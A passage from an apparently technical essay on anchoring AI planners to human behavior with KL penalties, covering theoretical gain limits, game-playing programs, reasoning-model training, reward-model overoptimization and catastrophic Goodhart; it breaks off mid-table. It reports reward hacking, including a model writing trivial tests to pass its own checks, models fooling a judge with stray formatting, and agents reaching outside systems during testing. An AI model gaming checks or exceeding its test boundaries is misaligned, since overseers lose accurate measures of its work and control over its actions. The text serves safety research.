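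gain ≤ σ · √(2 · KL)

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves this result and notes that a better algorithm cannot get around it. In earlier experiments with language models, reward grew roughly with the square root of the divergence. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives a limit of the same form for improvement in the true reward.

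Once a planner is at the limit, doubling its gain therefore requires at least four times the divergence from the anchor. Greater intelligence doesn't raise the limit, because it depends only on the divergence budget and the spread of the anchor's own results.

The performance loss looks smaller when we compare it with a simple way of using a budget, which is to sample *n* plans from the anchor and keep the highest-scoring one. Mroueh shows that, under fairly mild conditions, this method diverges from the anchor by at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats.

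| KL budget, nats | Largest possible gain, in standard deviations | Number of plans to choose the best from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 6 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 400 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 60,000 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 1.3 billion |
| 184 | 19.2 | about 10^80 |

A planner allowed 20 nats of divergence from human behavior can behave like the best of 1.3 billion human attempts at the whole task. Most people would call that superhuman for a short proof or a single design.

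A planner gains more from the same budget when its advantage is made up of many small improvements. If the rewards from forty decisions add up, a planner can do one standard deviation better than people at every decision using half a nat each time, or 20 nats in all. Choosing the best of three human suggestions each time uses about 17 nats over the same forty decisions. A planner whose advantage lies in one long chain of bizarre choices gains almost nothing until its budget covers most of the chain. An anchor therefore limits a planner much less if it does ordinary work extremely well than if it works in a way no person would.

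The limit also depends on the anchor. If high rewards are more common under the anchor than under a bell curve, the gain can grow by an extra amount proportional to the divergence itself. Mroueh suggests looking for reference models with this property. A designer who finds an anchor too restrictive could therefore train it on more capable people before lowering λ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the formula gives a limit of √(KL/2), which reaches 1 at 2 nats and is uninformative beyond that. For pass-or-fail tasks, ln(1/*p*) is more useful.

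In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give theoretical support for loosening the penalty. They show that when the error in the reward has light tails, the best policy's true utility rises without limit as the penalty weakens. The reward models they measured were consistent with this condition. If the error has heavy tails, though, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. The case for a looser anchor therefore depends partly on the error having light tails, and Kwa and colleagues expect that future sources of reward could fail this condition.

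### Move 37

The best-known example of a good move that people would not play comes from Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished professional commentators, and it won the game. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000.

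A planner that always plays such a move diverges from the anchor by 9.2 nats. With a penalty of weight λ on that divergence, the planner plays the move at least half the time only if the move's advantage over the alternatives is 9.2λ or more. If the move raised the chance of winning by two percentage points (an invented figure), λ would have to be below about 0.002. At λ = 0.1, where anchored search in Diplomacy matched the imitation network's accuracy, the move would have to raise the chance of winning by 92 percentage points.

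A budget of ten nats for the whole game would cover the move but leave almost nothing for the rest of the game, and 20 nats would cover two such moves. A budget suits a planner that is mostly conventional but occasionally makes an inspired move, while a strong penalty prevents such moves unless the reward is enormous. This flexibility worries people who want restraint, because one very unusual action may be enough to cause a disaster.

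AlphaGo found move 37 using a search guided by a network trained on human games. The search weighed the network's suggestions by a rule much like the one in the later chess and Go experiments. Under that rule, the anchor is about 45 times weaker in a search of 100,000 visits than in one of 50. Move 37 is therefore evidence that a human prior can guide a planner without confining it, provided that enough search can override the prior. But allowing that override gives up most of the restraint a safety designer wants.

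### Human data in Go, chess and StarCraft

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* that after three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. They also trained a similar network to imitate human players. That network predicted professional moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

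A larger AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Master, a version first trained on human games, by 89 games to 11. This result does not isolate the effect of the human games, because Master also used board features that its programmers had designed by hand. Master was still far stronger than any person, so starting from human games had not kept it at a human level.

Self-play training didn't penalize any of these programs for departing from human style. The results show that human data are unnecessary in Go and that the strongest play is some way from human play, but they don't show how much a given λ would have weakened the programs. The anchored Go searches come closer to measuring that effect, and they too got stronger as the anchor loosened, at least over the range Jacob and colleagues tried.

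Chess provides evidence that moves outside the human record can still make sense to people. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. They kept ideas that seemed to be missing from human games and could be taught to another network through examples. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions illustrating these ideas on their own, then studied AlphaZero's moves. They did better on new positions afterward.

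The study had only four players, but it shows a weakness in using past behavior as the standard. An anchor trained on the old games would penalize moves that experts might endorse after some instruction. A record of past behavior is therefore too narrow if the aim is to keep a planner within what people would accept. A designer could fix this by adding moves to the data once people understand them, so that the anchor loosens as fast as people learn.

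StarCraft II, by contrast, is evidence against loosening the anchor. Players choose among a vast number of possible actions many times a minute and learn only much later whether their choices worked. When Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues removed parts of the human data from AlphaStar's training, the agents were weaker, and an agent trained with no human data was much weaker. One use of the human data was a penalty for departing from the imitation network, so an anchor made the agent stronger in this game. However, AlphaStar reached only the level of the best few players in a thousand and did not surpass people by as wide a margin as AlphaGo Zero did.

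The difference seems to come from how easily a planner can discover good play without human examples. A Go program has a few hundred legal moves at most, and it can play millions of games with a perfect simulator. In StarCraft, random exploration rarely leads to good play, and in Diplomacy a self-taught program learns conventions that nobody else follows. Open-world tasks resemble StarCraft and Diplomacy in these respects, which suggests that an anchor would help a planner at first. It would hold the planner back later, when the planner can improve on its own and has little left to learn from human examples.

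### Dropping the penalty in reasoning models

In 2025, some language model developers decided that they had reached that stage in mathematics. *DAPO* (2025), a report by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition problems with no KL penalty. According to the report, RLHF aims to adjust a model's behavior without moving it far from its starting point, but a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning moves far from that point anyway, so the penalty is unnecessary.

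A rule gave a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. The developers converted the answers to whole numbers so that a program could check them reliably. They chose this rule because learned reward models are prone to exploitation, and preventing exploitation is also the main safety reason for having an anchor. If the checker is sound, the developers want the model to find unfamiliar methods that reach the right answer.

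The trained model scored 50% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30% for the first attempt with a standard algorithm. But the report attributes the improvement, step by step, to five other changes, such as how it handles overlong answers, and no experiment isolates the effect of removing the penalty. The reason given for removing it, that training carries a model far from its anchor, would also be circular as a safety argument, because a restraining anchor is supposed to prevent that.

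Two other studies from 2025 did compare training with and without the penalty. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with three different rewards. The table gives its average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Reward | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| Correct answers, with a preference for short ones | 52.6% | 52.8% |
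| Correct answers, with a preference for relevant ones | 54.1% | 53.3% |

The differences are under one point and vary in direction, which is unsurprising because the penalty strength was only 0.001. Even if the penalty applied to the total divergence over a whole answer, that divergence would have to reach 1,000 nats to cancel a reward of 1. Removing an anchor this weak gives little evidence about the value of a strong one.

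*APO* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect in a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. Without the penalty, the model learned faster at first and did better on a test of visual mathematics for most of the training, but then it got worse while the anchored model kept improving. The unanchored model was also less stable and did worse on general tests unrelated to the training. *APO* attributes this to the model forgetting what it originally knew as it moved away from the reference.

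They weaken the anchor on correct answers to hard questions. The model tries each question several times, and the more attempts fail, the weaker the penalty on the successful ones. If half fail, the penalty falls to about 74% of its normal strength, and if nine in ten fail, it falls to 24%. A model trained this way, with an added penalty for long wrong answers, improved from 57.8% to 66.2% on the visual mathematics test and also did better on the two general tests.

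This is the most careful proposal for a looser anchor, because it gives the planner freedom only where that freedom has been shown to help. But it relies completely on the checker. The method can't distinguish a correct answer that the model rarely finds from a trick that fools the checker, so it would weaken the penalty on both.

Even without a KL penalty, most of these algorithms limit how fast a model can change. They use clipping, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set proportion in each round. With the usual setting of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.2%. *DAPO* raised the setting to 28% because 20% held back unlikely tokens too much.

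Clipping keeps training steady, but it does not keep the model near any fixed standard of behavior, because it compares the model with its own recent version rather than the original. If a token's probability can rise by 20% per round, it can go from 1% to more than half in 22 rounds, and from one in a million to more than half in about 72.

### Anchors that follow the planner

Other developers keep the penalty but move the reference. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) reduced the reward as the reasoning got longer, so that models would learn to reach correct answers with less writing. A model that adapts too quickly to this reward can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. To prevent this, they penalized divergence from a reference model, which they replaced with the current model at regular intervals.

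As intended, the method made a 7-billion-parameter model write 22% less on a set of school mathematics problems, with no loss of accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues say the moving reference lets the anchor follow progress without a single large drift. They chose how often to reset the reference by looking for the highest accuracy, a criterion that suits their purpose but is unrelated to staying close to the original model.

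A chain of small drifts can go as far as a large one. Suppose that training reaches the best anchored policy before each reset. The first phase multiplies the anchor's probabilities by exp(*r*/λ), and the second multiplies the result by exp(*r*/λ) again. After *k* phases, the policy is

π(a) = τ(a) · exp(k · r(a)/λ) / Z

which is exactly what a fixed anchor would produce at strength λ/*k*. Ten phases at λ = 0.1 are equivalent to one phase at λ = 0.01.

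The invented Diplomacy turn, in which the anchor gives the convoy a probability of 1%, shows how little of this appears in the penalty. With λ = 0.1 and a reset after each phase, the planner changes as follows:

| Phases completed | Probability of convoy | KL from the latest reference, nats | KL from the original anchor, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 23% | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 70% | 0.13 | 2.7 |
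| 10 | 99.7% | 0.002 | 4.6 |

Each phase ends within about 0.13 nats of its own reference, and the ten divergences add up to about 0.6 nats. The final policy is still 4.6 nats from the original anchor, because the KL divergences between successive policies do not sum to the divergence between the first and the last. A developer who watched only the penalty would see it shrink toward zero as the planner settled on an order that people almost never give.

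Real training usually stops short of the best policy in each phase, so the drift would be slower than in the table but in the same direction. The same drift also occurs whenever developers use a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning as the reference for the next, a practice that Lambert's textbook describes. Developers who want both steady training and a fixed standard could keep two references, a recent one to limit how fast the policy changes and the original one to limit how much it changes in total.

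Adding moves to the human data once experts have understood them, as the chess study suggests, would also shift the anchor, but only with the experts' approval. In Ayoub and colleagues' method, the planner's own progress shifts the anchor, whether or not anyone has looked at what the planner learned.

### How much of the gain is within reach

Cohen and colleagues concede that anchoring cannot achieve the highest possible performance. They claim that a planner anchored to a suitably cautious imitator could perform at a decent superhuman level without causing a catastrophe. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the useful gain a planner can achieve while staying close to the imitator's behavior.

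*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) gives a partial answer in its study of how reinforcement learning explores. It uses a measure called the coverage coefficient, which is the probability that the best anchored policy gives an answer divided by the probability that the starting model gives it, for the question and answer where this ratio is largest. The coefficient is roughly how many answers a developer would have to draw from the starting model to find a good one by luck.

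They prove that any algorithm in their framework, which learns by drawing samples from the model, needs a number of samples at least proportional to the smaller of two quantities:

- the coverage coefficient;
- exp(*R*/λ), where *R* is the highest possible reward.

Clever exploration can reduce the number of answers that somebody has to grade, but it cannot remove this cost in computation.

The coverage coefficient is always at least exp(KL), because KL is the average log ratio and the largest log ratio can't be smaller than the average. If the best anchored policy lies more than 20 nats from the starting model, its coverage coefficient is above 485 million. A 20-nat budget would therefore mainly exclude policies that a planner that learns by sampling whole answers could hardly have found anyway. Such a planner couldn't reach the forty-step plan, at 184 nats, with or without an anchor.

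A strong anchor makes the search manageable by ruling out policies that would take too long to find. With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the second quantity is about 22,000, however poor the coverage. Weakening the anchor to λ = 0.01 raises it to about 10^43.

The theorem concerns the hardest problems in a simplified setting, where the model's policies have a particular mathematical form. In practice, a model can learn from easy questions in ways that help with hard ones, and its later samples come from an already improved policy. That may be why real reasoning models have moved so far. Kini and colleagues, for example, found that GRPO had moved a small model hundreds of nats from its starting point on toxicity prompts. Some of that drift surely reflects length and style, which the planner would not need to change to get better results, but a 20-nat cap would have excluded that part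 along with the rest.

A fixed budget becomes more restrictive as answers get longer. *DAPO* allowed answers of up to 20,480 tokens. Over an answer of that length, a budget of 20 nats allows an average shift of about a thousandth of a nat per token, and an average shift of a hundredth of a nat per token would use about 205 nats. A budget that allows brilliant short answers could therefore prevent a model from learning to reason at length.

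Feedback during the task also makes good plans easier to find. Foster and colleagues show that, under additional assumptions, a planner that explores step by step needs good coverage only of the individual tokens, not the whole answer. In the forty-step plan, a planner that could tell after each choice whether it was on the right track would need about 100 tries per choice, or 4,000 in all, instead of 10^80. A value network gives a Go program something like this ability. Planners that can reliably judge intermediate steps can find good plans hundreds of nats from human behavior, so an anchor would significantly limit their performance.

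A budget that is too tight for long reasoning can still let the planner make a rare disaster much more likely. With 9.2 nats, the amount needed for move 37, the planner could in the worst case raise the probability of a one-in-a-trillion disaster to about 36%.

A quantilizer's cap on the largest ratio again limits disasters much better than a cap on average divergence. If the planner can be at most 10,000 times as likely as people to choose any whole plan, it can still make a one-in-10,000 success almost certain, with the same divergence of 9.2 nats. But it can raise the probability of the one-in-a-trillion disaster only to one in 100 million. So a designer who needs superhuman results would do better to allow a large ratio than a large average divergence, provided the anchor gives such a rare disaster the right probability.

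## Exact game scores and flawed learned rewards

How tightly to anchor a planner depends on how far the designer can trust the planner's score. In chess, Go, Hanabi and Diplomacy, the rules define the score, and the researchers wanted their programs to maximize it. Even a surprising way of winning counted as success. The researchers therefore didn't need the anchor to keep a planner from pursuing a wrong goal.

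### Wrong estimates and wrong goals

Game planners judge unfinished games with learned value networks, which make errors. In the invented Diplomacy turn, the planner valued the convoy at 0.60. Suppose the convoy really leads to a score of 0.20. Self-play will expose the mistake, because the program plays the convoy many times, counts the supply centers at the end of each game and trains the network on the results.

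Suppose instead that a bug makes the scoring software record 0.60 for the convoy when the true result is 0.20. Each new game then confirms the estimate. More training or deeper search can correct a wrong estimate, but if the score itself is wrong, they only help the planner increase that faulty score.

The game experiments all used correct scores, but some included wrong estimates. An anchor in Hanabi made up for unreliable guesses about hidden cards, and BRBot learned to exploit mistakes in its model of human players.

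Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, draw a similar distinction using AlphaGo's move 37. They attribute the move's success to the exact reward in Go. If the reward might be wrong, a baffling action with a high reward could be a good strategy that people never discovered, or a bad action whose reward is unreliable because the situation is so unfamiliar. Even StarCraft is less clear-cut than chess, they note, because people may assume limits on things like actions per minute that the score leaves out. Writing a reward that matches what the designer wants is much harder for conversation or computer use.

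In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a planner exploited a gap in its reward. A version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, it was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, the test used a list that was already in order, and the code returned the list unchanged. The model earned high rewards, but its code did badly on tests the researchers had held back.

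Training each step only on its own reward prevented the model from writing tests to make the next step easier, because it gained nothing by doing so. This method limits how far ahead a planner can pursue reward, whereas an anchor limits how far the planner departs from human behavior.

### How far developers can push a reward model

A reward model trained on human judgments is an estimate of what people want. But if developers keep it fixed while training the language model, its mistakes go uncorrected and maximizing its score effectively becomes the goal.

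Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimizing a language model against a flawed learned reward. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of answers. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy, using reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, and tracked the gold reward. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

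The proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

- best-of-*n*: d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · ln d)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Roughly, α reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and β how quickly its errors outweigh that help. According to these formulas, best-of-*n* loses all its gains when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times.

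Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, or about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so developers could optimize against them further. A language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring about more capable planners, but the researchers tried only two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They warn that the pattern may not hold once models can.

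Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the model earned a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, but not a higher gold reward. Changing the strength of the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier or later. They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

Gao and colleagues' experiments support limiting how far a planner moves from its starting point, because the gold reward fell only at larger divergences. They don't show that a penalty makes the planner behave better within that limit. A developer also has to know where to set the limit, and the researchers could find where the gold reward peaked only because they could measure it. The right limit also depends on the training method, since reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-*n* for similar improvements.

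Collecting fresh human judgments during training can help. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the training into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β · d · ln *k* to the final gold reward. New judgments can then correct the reward model's errors, somewhat as later game results correct those of a value network. But this works only where people can tell good answers from bad ones.

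*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have since found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. It also notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find a formula for its effect. Their curves therefore don't let a developer calculate a safe KL budget for a given set of human judgments.

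### When rare rewards are enormous

Gao and colleagues measured particular reward models. Kwa and colleagues studied KL penalties in general and found that what a penalty can guarantee depends on how common very large reward errors are. They treat the reward as true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

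Suppose that under the anchor, the probability of a reward above *t* is 1/*t*², for any *t* of at least 1, and that very high rewards are entirely due to error. A reward above 10,000 then has a probability of one in 100 million. A planner can raise that probability to 0.1% and otherwise behave exactly like the anchor. Every one of those rewards is above 10,000, so the average reward goes up by at least 10. The actual increase is about 20, because rewards above 10,000 average 20,000 in this example. The KL divergence is

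0.001 · ln(0.001/0.00000001) + 0.999 · ln 0.999 ≈ 0.01 nats

The same increase in reward requires even less divergence if the planner goes for larger and rarer rewards:

| Rewards the planner makes more common | Probability under the anchor | Probability under the planner | Increase in average reward | KL divergence, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | about 20 | 0.60 |
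| Above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | about 20 | 0.08 |
| Above 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | about 20 | 0.01 |
| Above 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 0.001% | about 20 | 0.00015 |

Raising λ doesn't solve this. Even at λ = 1,000, the penalty on the third policy is about 10.5, roughly half the planner's gain. If rewards followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 20 would require a divergence of at least 200 nats.

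Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves as large an increase in reward as we choose with as small a divergence from the anchor as we choose. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The planner in the third row behaves like the anchor 99.9% of the time, so its ordinary work is no more useful than before. In the remaining 0.1% it does whatever produces the erroneous reward, which could be very harmful if the agent has real powers.

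The usual solution to the anchored objective also fails when the reward has a heavy tail, because the constant Z that it divides by is infinite. The planner can always improve its score by pursuing rarer outcomes, so no best policy exists.

Quantilizers are affected too, since they in effect keep only the actions that score above some threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is independent of utility and has a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average utility back to what it was with no threshold. The quantilizer's bound on harm still holds, but the quantilizer then takes extra risk without improving average utility.

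Kwa and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training would find these policies. They think that with a fixed penalty, reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, possibly with some real improvement. They worry more about developers capping the divergence or adjusting λ to hold it at a target. They imagine a planner that can vary the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. Once its reward is large, a planner under a cap earns more by letting the quality of its ordinary answers fall than by exploiting less often.

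Kwa and colleagues' result for light-tailed errors is more encouraging, since weakening the penalty can keep raising true utility, but it requires the error to be independent of that utility. They give an example in which this fails. Utility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is exact except for answers within one standard deviation of the average, which get a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Selecting for a high score then mostly selects mediocre answers with large positive errors. They suggest that errors that depend on utility could explain why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall.

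### What the tests of reward models found

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and 16,000 chatbot-written texts with the larger one. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and the larger model's scores on the chatbot's texts were close to a bell curve, which suggests light tails. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores on random tokens also had light tails.

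Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that earned unusually high rewards from the larger model. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. A policy that used it 1% of the time would diverge from the chatbot by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. In the heavy-tailed example, a planner gained 20 with a thousandth of that divergence. But they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so they can't rule out larger rewards elsewhere.

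Bounded rewards remove the problem. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, changing the planner's behavior 0.1% of the time can raise the average by at most 0.001. To gain 0.5, the planner has to change its behavior at least half the time. If it does so with an action the anchor takes once in 100 million times, its divergence from the anchor is about 8.5 nats. The designer has to limit each reward rather than just the average, because a planner can still reach a limit on the average through a few enormous rewards.

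Bounding the reward can introduce its own errors when the real stakes are unbounded. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that, if its rewards were clipped, would have no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

Game scores are bounded. A Diplomacy score can't exceed 1, a Hanabi score can't exceed 25, and a Go program wins or loses. So the heavy-tailed failure couldn't have appeared in the game experiments, however weak the anchor was.

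### Passing the check without doing the task

Developers of reasoning models often use bounded rewards, giving 1 if a checking program accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The checker can still accept a wrong answer, such as code that passes the available tests but fails on other inputs.

An anchored policy keeps equally rewarded answers in the anchor's proportions. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that, for any given question, the penalty therefore affects how often the planner produces accepted answers but not what proportion of them are wrong.

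This matters for very capable planners. Suppose a problem is so hard that the anchor solves it once in 10,000 attempts but fools the checker once in 100.

| Anchor strength λ | Correct answer | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 0.01% | 1% | 99% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 2.7% | 97.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 59.6% | 39.8% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 98.6% | 0.4% |

At every strength, 99% of the accepted answers are wrong. On an easy problem that the anchor solves 30% of the time, the same 1% chance of fooling the checker would make only about 3% of accepted answers wrong. A human anchor therefore helps least on problems that people almost never solve, because wrong answers that fool the checker may be much more common there than correct ones.

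Actual training doesn't follow the formula exactly. A neural network uses the same parameters for every question, so a change that helps on one question affects its answers to others. Li and colleagues studied this with a tiny network that answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The checker always accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem, but the researchers varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer.

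Before training, an average of about 13% of the probability on accepted answers was on wrong ones. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share averaged 16% after training, though results varied widely and it fell in five of the ten runs. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points.

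This happens because the network becomes more likely to give a particular wrong answer on every problem each time the checker accepts it, and less likely each time the checker rejects it. A trick that works on only a few tasks may therefore disappear, while one that works on most tasks can become much more common than it was under the anchor. In a separate test, two corrections that removed the same number of checker errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. This is a very small model of the problem, but it suggests that a flaw common to many tasks is more concerning than the checker's overall error rate would indicate.

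### What happened when researchers varied the penalty

Several experiments from 2026 varied or removed the KL penalty on language models trained against a flawed grader. Their results differ on how much the penalty helps.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model against a judge, another language model that grades answers. A larger model served as the gold standard. The trained model exploited the judge in much the same way with no penalty as with λ values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, which agrees with what Gao and colleagues found.

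The penalty made a much bigger difference in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two models on school mathematics problems, using either a rule that checked the final answer or a small language model as the judge. The language model could see the correct answer, but the trained models learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The table shows true accuracy on new problems.

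| Reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

This comparison is relevant to the difference between games and the open world because the task stays the same and only the quality of the reward changes. With the rule, which is close to an exact score, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and barely changed the larger model's. With the judge, the penalty kept the larger model's accuracy from collapsing to 1.9%. An anchor can therefore be essential with a flawed reward even if it seems unnecessary with an exact score. But the penalty did little for the smaller model with the judge, and each result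 for the larger model comes from a single run.

The type of exploit may explain why the penalty worked here and not in the other experiment. Stray brackets and invented tags are improbable under the original model, so they incur a large penalty, while an ordinary-looking answer that persuaded the judge would incur little. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the formula, which penalizes improbable text whether or not it is dishonest.

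For the last column, Ackermann and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the training gradient. This steers training toward policies whose reward doesn't change much when the model's parameters change slightly. They argue that many exploits depend on narrow peaks in the reward, and their method avoids these without holding the model near its starting point. The gradient penalty did better than the KL penalty in every row, although they acknowledge it could fail if a reward is wrong over a broad, flat region.

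They also trained models on a learned reward model for general instructions, and stopped each run early based on its performance during training. Even with early stopping, a grader preferred the model's answers 4 to 9 percentage points more often with the KL penalty than without it. The penalty therefore improved on early stopping alone in these runs, unlike in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

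In a summarization test with a gold reward model, repeatedly resetting the reference model raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62% to 78%. No fixed penalty strength did as well, even though a series of resets theoretically has the same effect as a weaker penalty. Two training methods with the same theoretical optimum can therefore differ greatly in how much they lead a model to exploit the reward, so a developer can't judge how safe a training run is from λ alone.

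*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports a more familiar trade-off. A stronger penalty kept a model's writing closer to human writing but limited its reward, and removing the penalty did the opposite. The paper proposes adding a second reward, from a network trained to distinguish the model's output from human demonstrations. In a test where 10% of the demonstrations exploited the main reward, this method was nearly as accurate as training on the true reward, with very little exploitation. This is probably because once exploits become common in the model's output, the network classifies them as the model's work and lowers their reward. The paper warns that this method won't always prevent exploitation, and the method depends on people mostly demonstrating the behavior developers want.

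An alternative is to use new information about the grader's mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a language model that earned more reward from a checker while giving fewer correct answers. A correction based on audits reversed the trend. A KL penalty can't supply this information, because it only compares the planner with the anchor. To make such a correction in the open world, developers need a person or another system that can recognize wrong answers that the checker accepted.

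## Bounded moves and open-ended actions

An anchor compares a planner's actions with people's actions, but designers worry about the harm the planner's actions lead to. In a board game, the rules closely tie actions to their consequences. A Diplomacy unit has about 26 valid orders on average, each telling it to hold, move, support another unit or convoy one. A player with ten units can combine these in more than 100 trillion ways, but every move still comes from a finite list, the rules determine exactly what it does, and the worst it can do is lose the game.

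An agent that works through a computer outputs tokens that form programs, messages and commands to other software. No rulebook lists what these can do. OpenAI later reported that its agents had reached outside systems during testing in July 2026. The test's boundary did not limit their possible actions the way a game's rules limit a player's moves.

### Candidate lists as a restraint

Diplomacy programs search a list of at most 30 likely actions per player instead of weighing trillions of combinations. The list limits the planner independently of the KL penalty, because an action that isn't on it has zero probability, even if the planner would have valued it highly.

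Suppose the program draws 1,000 sample actions from a network that gives some action a probability of one in a million. The action has about a 0.1% chance of being drawn. If it makes the list of candidates and the alternatives are all equally good, its expected score needs to be only about 0.14 percentage points higher than theirs for a planner anchored as weakly as Diplodocus usually was to choose it half the time. Nearly all the protection in this example comes from restricting the planner to the list.

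A designer gives up some of that protection by letting the planner extend the list. Bakhtin and colleagues describe a self-taught program, DORA, that extended its list using a method called double oracle to find actions its network had not proposed.

Language models have a rough counterpart to the Diplomacy list in top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens at each step. But it restricts only the next token, and every token of a harmful program can be among the most likely at its point in the text. A list of permitted tools is closer to the Diplomacy list, because a designer can check what each tool does. If one of those tools runs code that the agent writes, however, the agent's actions are open-ended again.

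### A few tokens that change an answer

A planner can take an improbable action and still diverge little from the anchor. Suppose an agent has to make a faulty program pass its tests. The anchor opens the program file 98% of the time and the file containing the tests 2% of the time. A planner that always opens the test file diverges from the anchor by ln 50, or 3.9 nats. The anchor itself may then predict edits to the tests, so the planner can follow it without diverging further until the tests pass, even though the program hasn't been fixed.

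Work on reasoning models suggests that a small share of tokens accounts for much of the effect of reinforcement learning. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared a 32-billion-parameter model with two versions of it trained on mathematics. One was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and the other with SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe. The researchers took answers written by each trained model and compared its probabilities for every next token with the original model's. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that ranges from 0 to 0.69 nats. It was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions, so further training doesn't always produce such sparse changes.

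The researchers then tested whether the remaining positions mattered. They let the original model write answers to problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, but took the next token from a trained model wherever the two disagreed strongly. They also did the reverse. The table counts only swaps that changed the token.

| Model writing the answer | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
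|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
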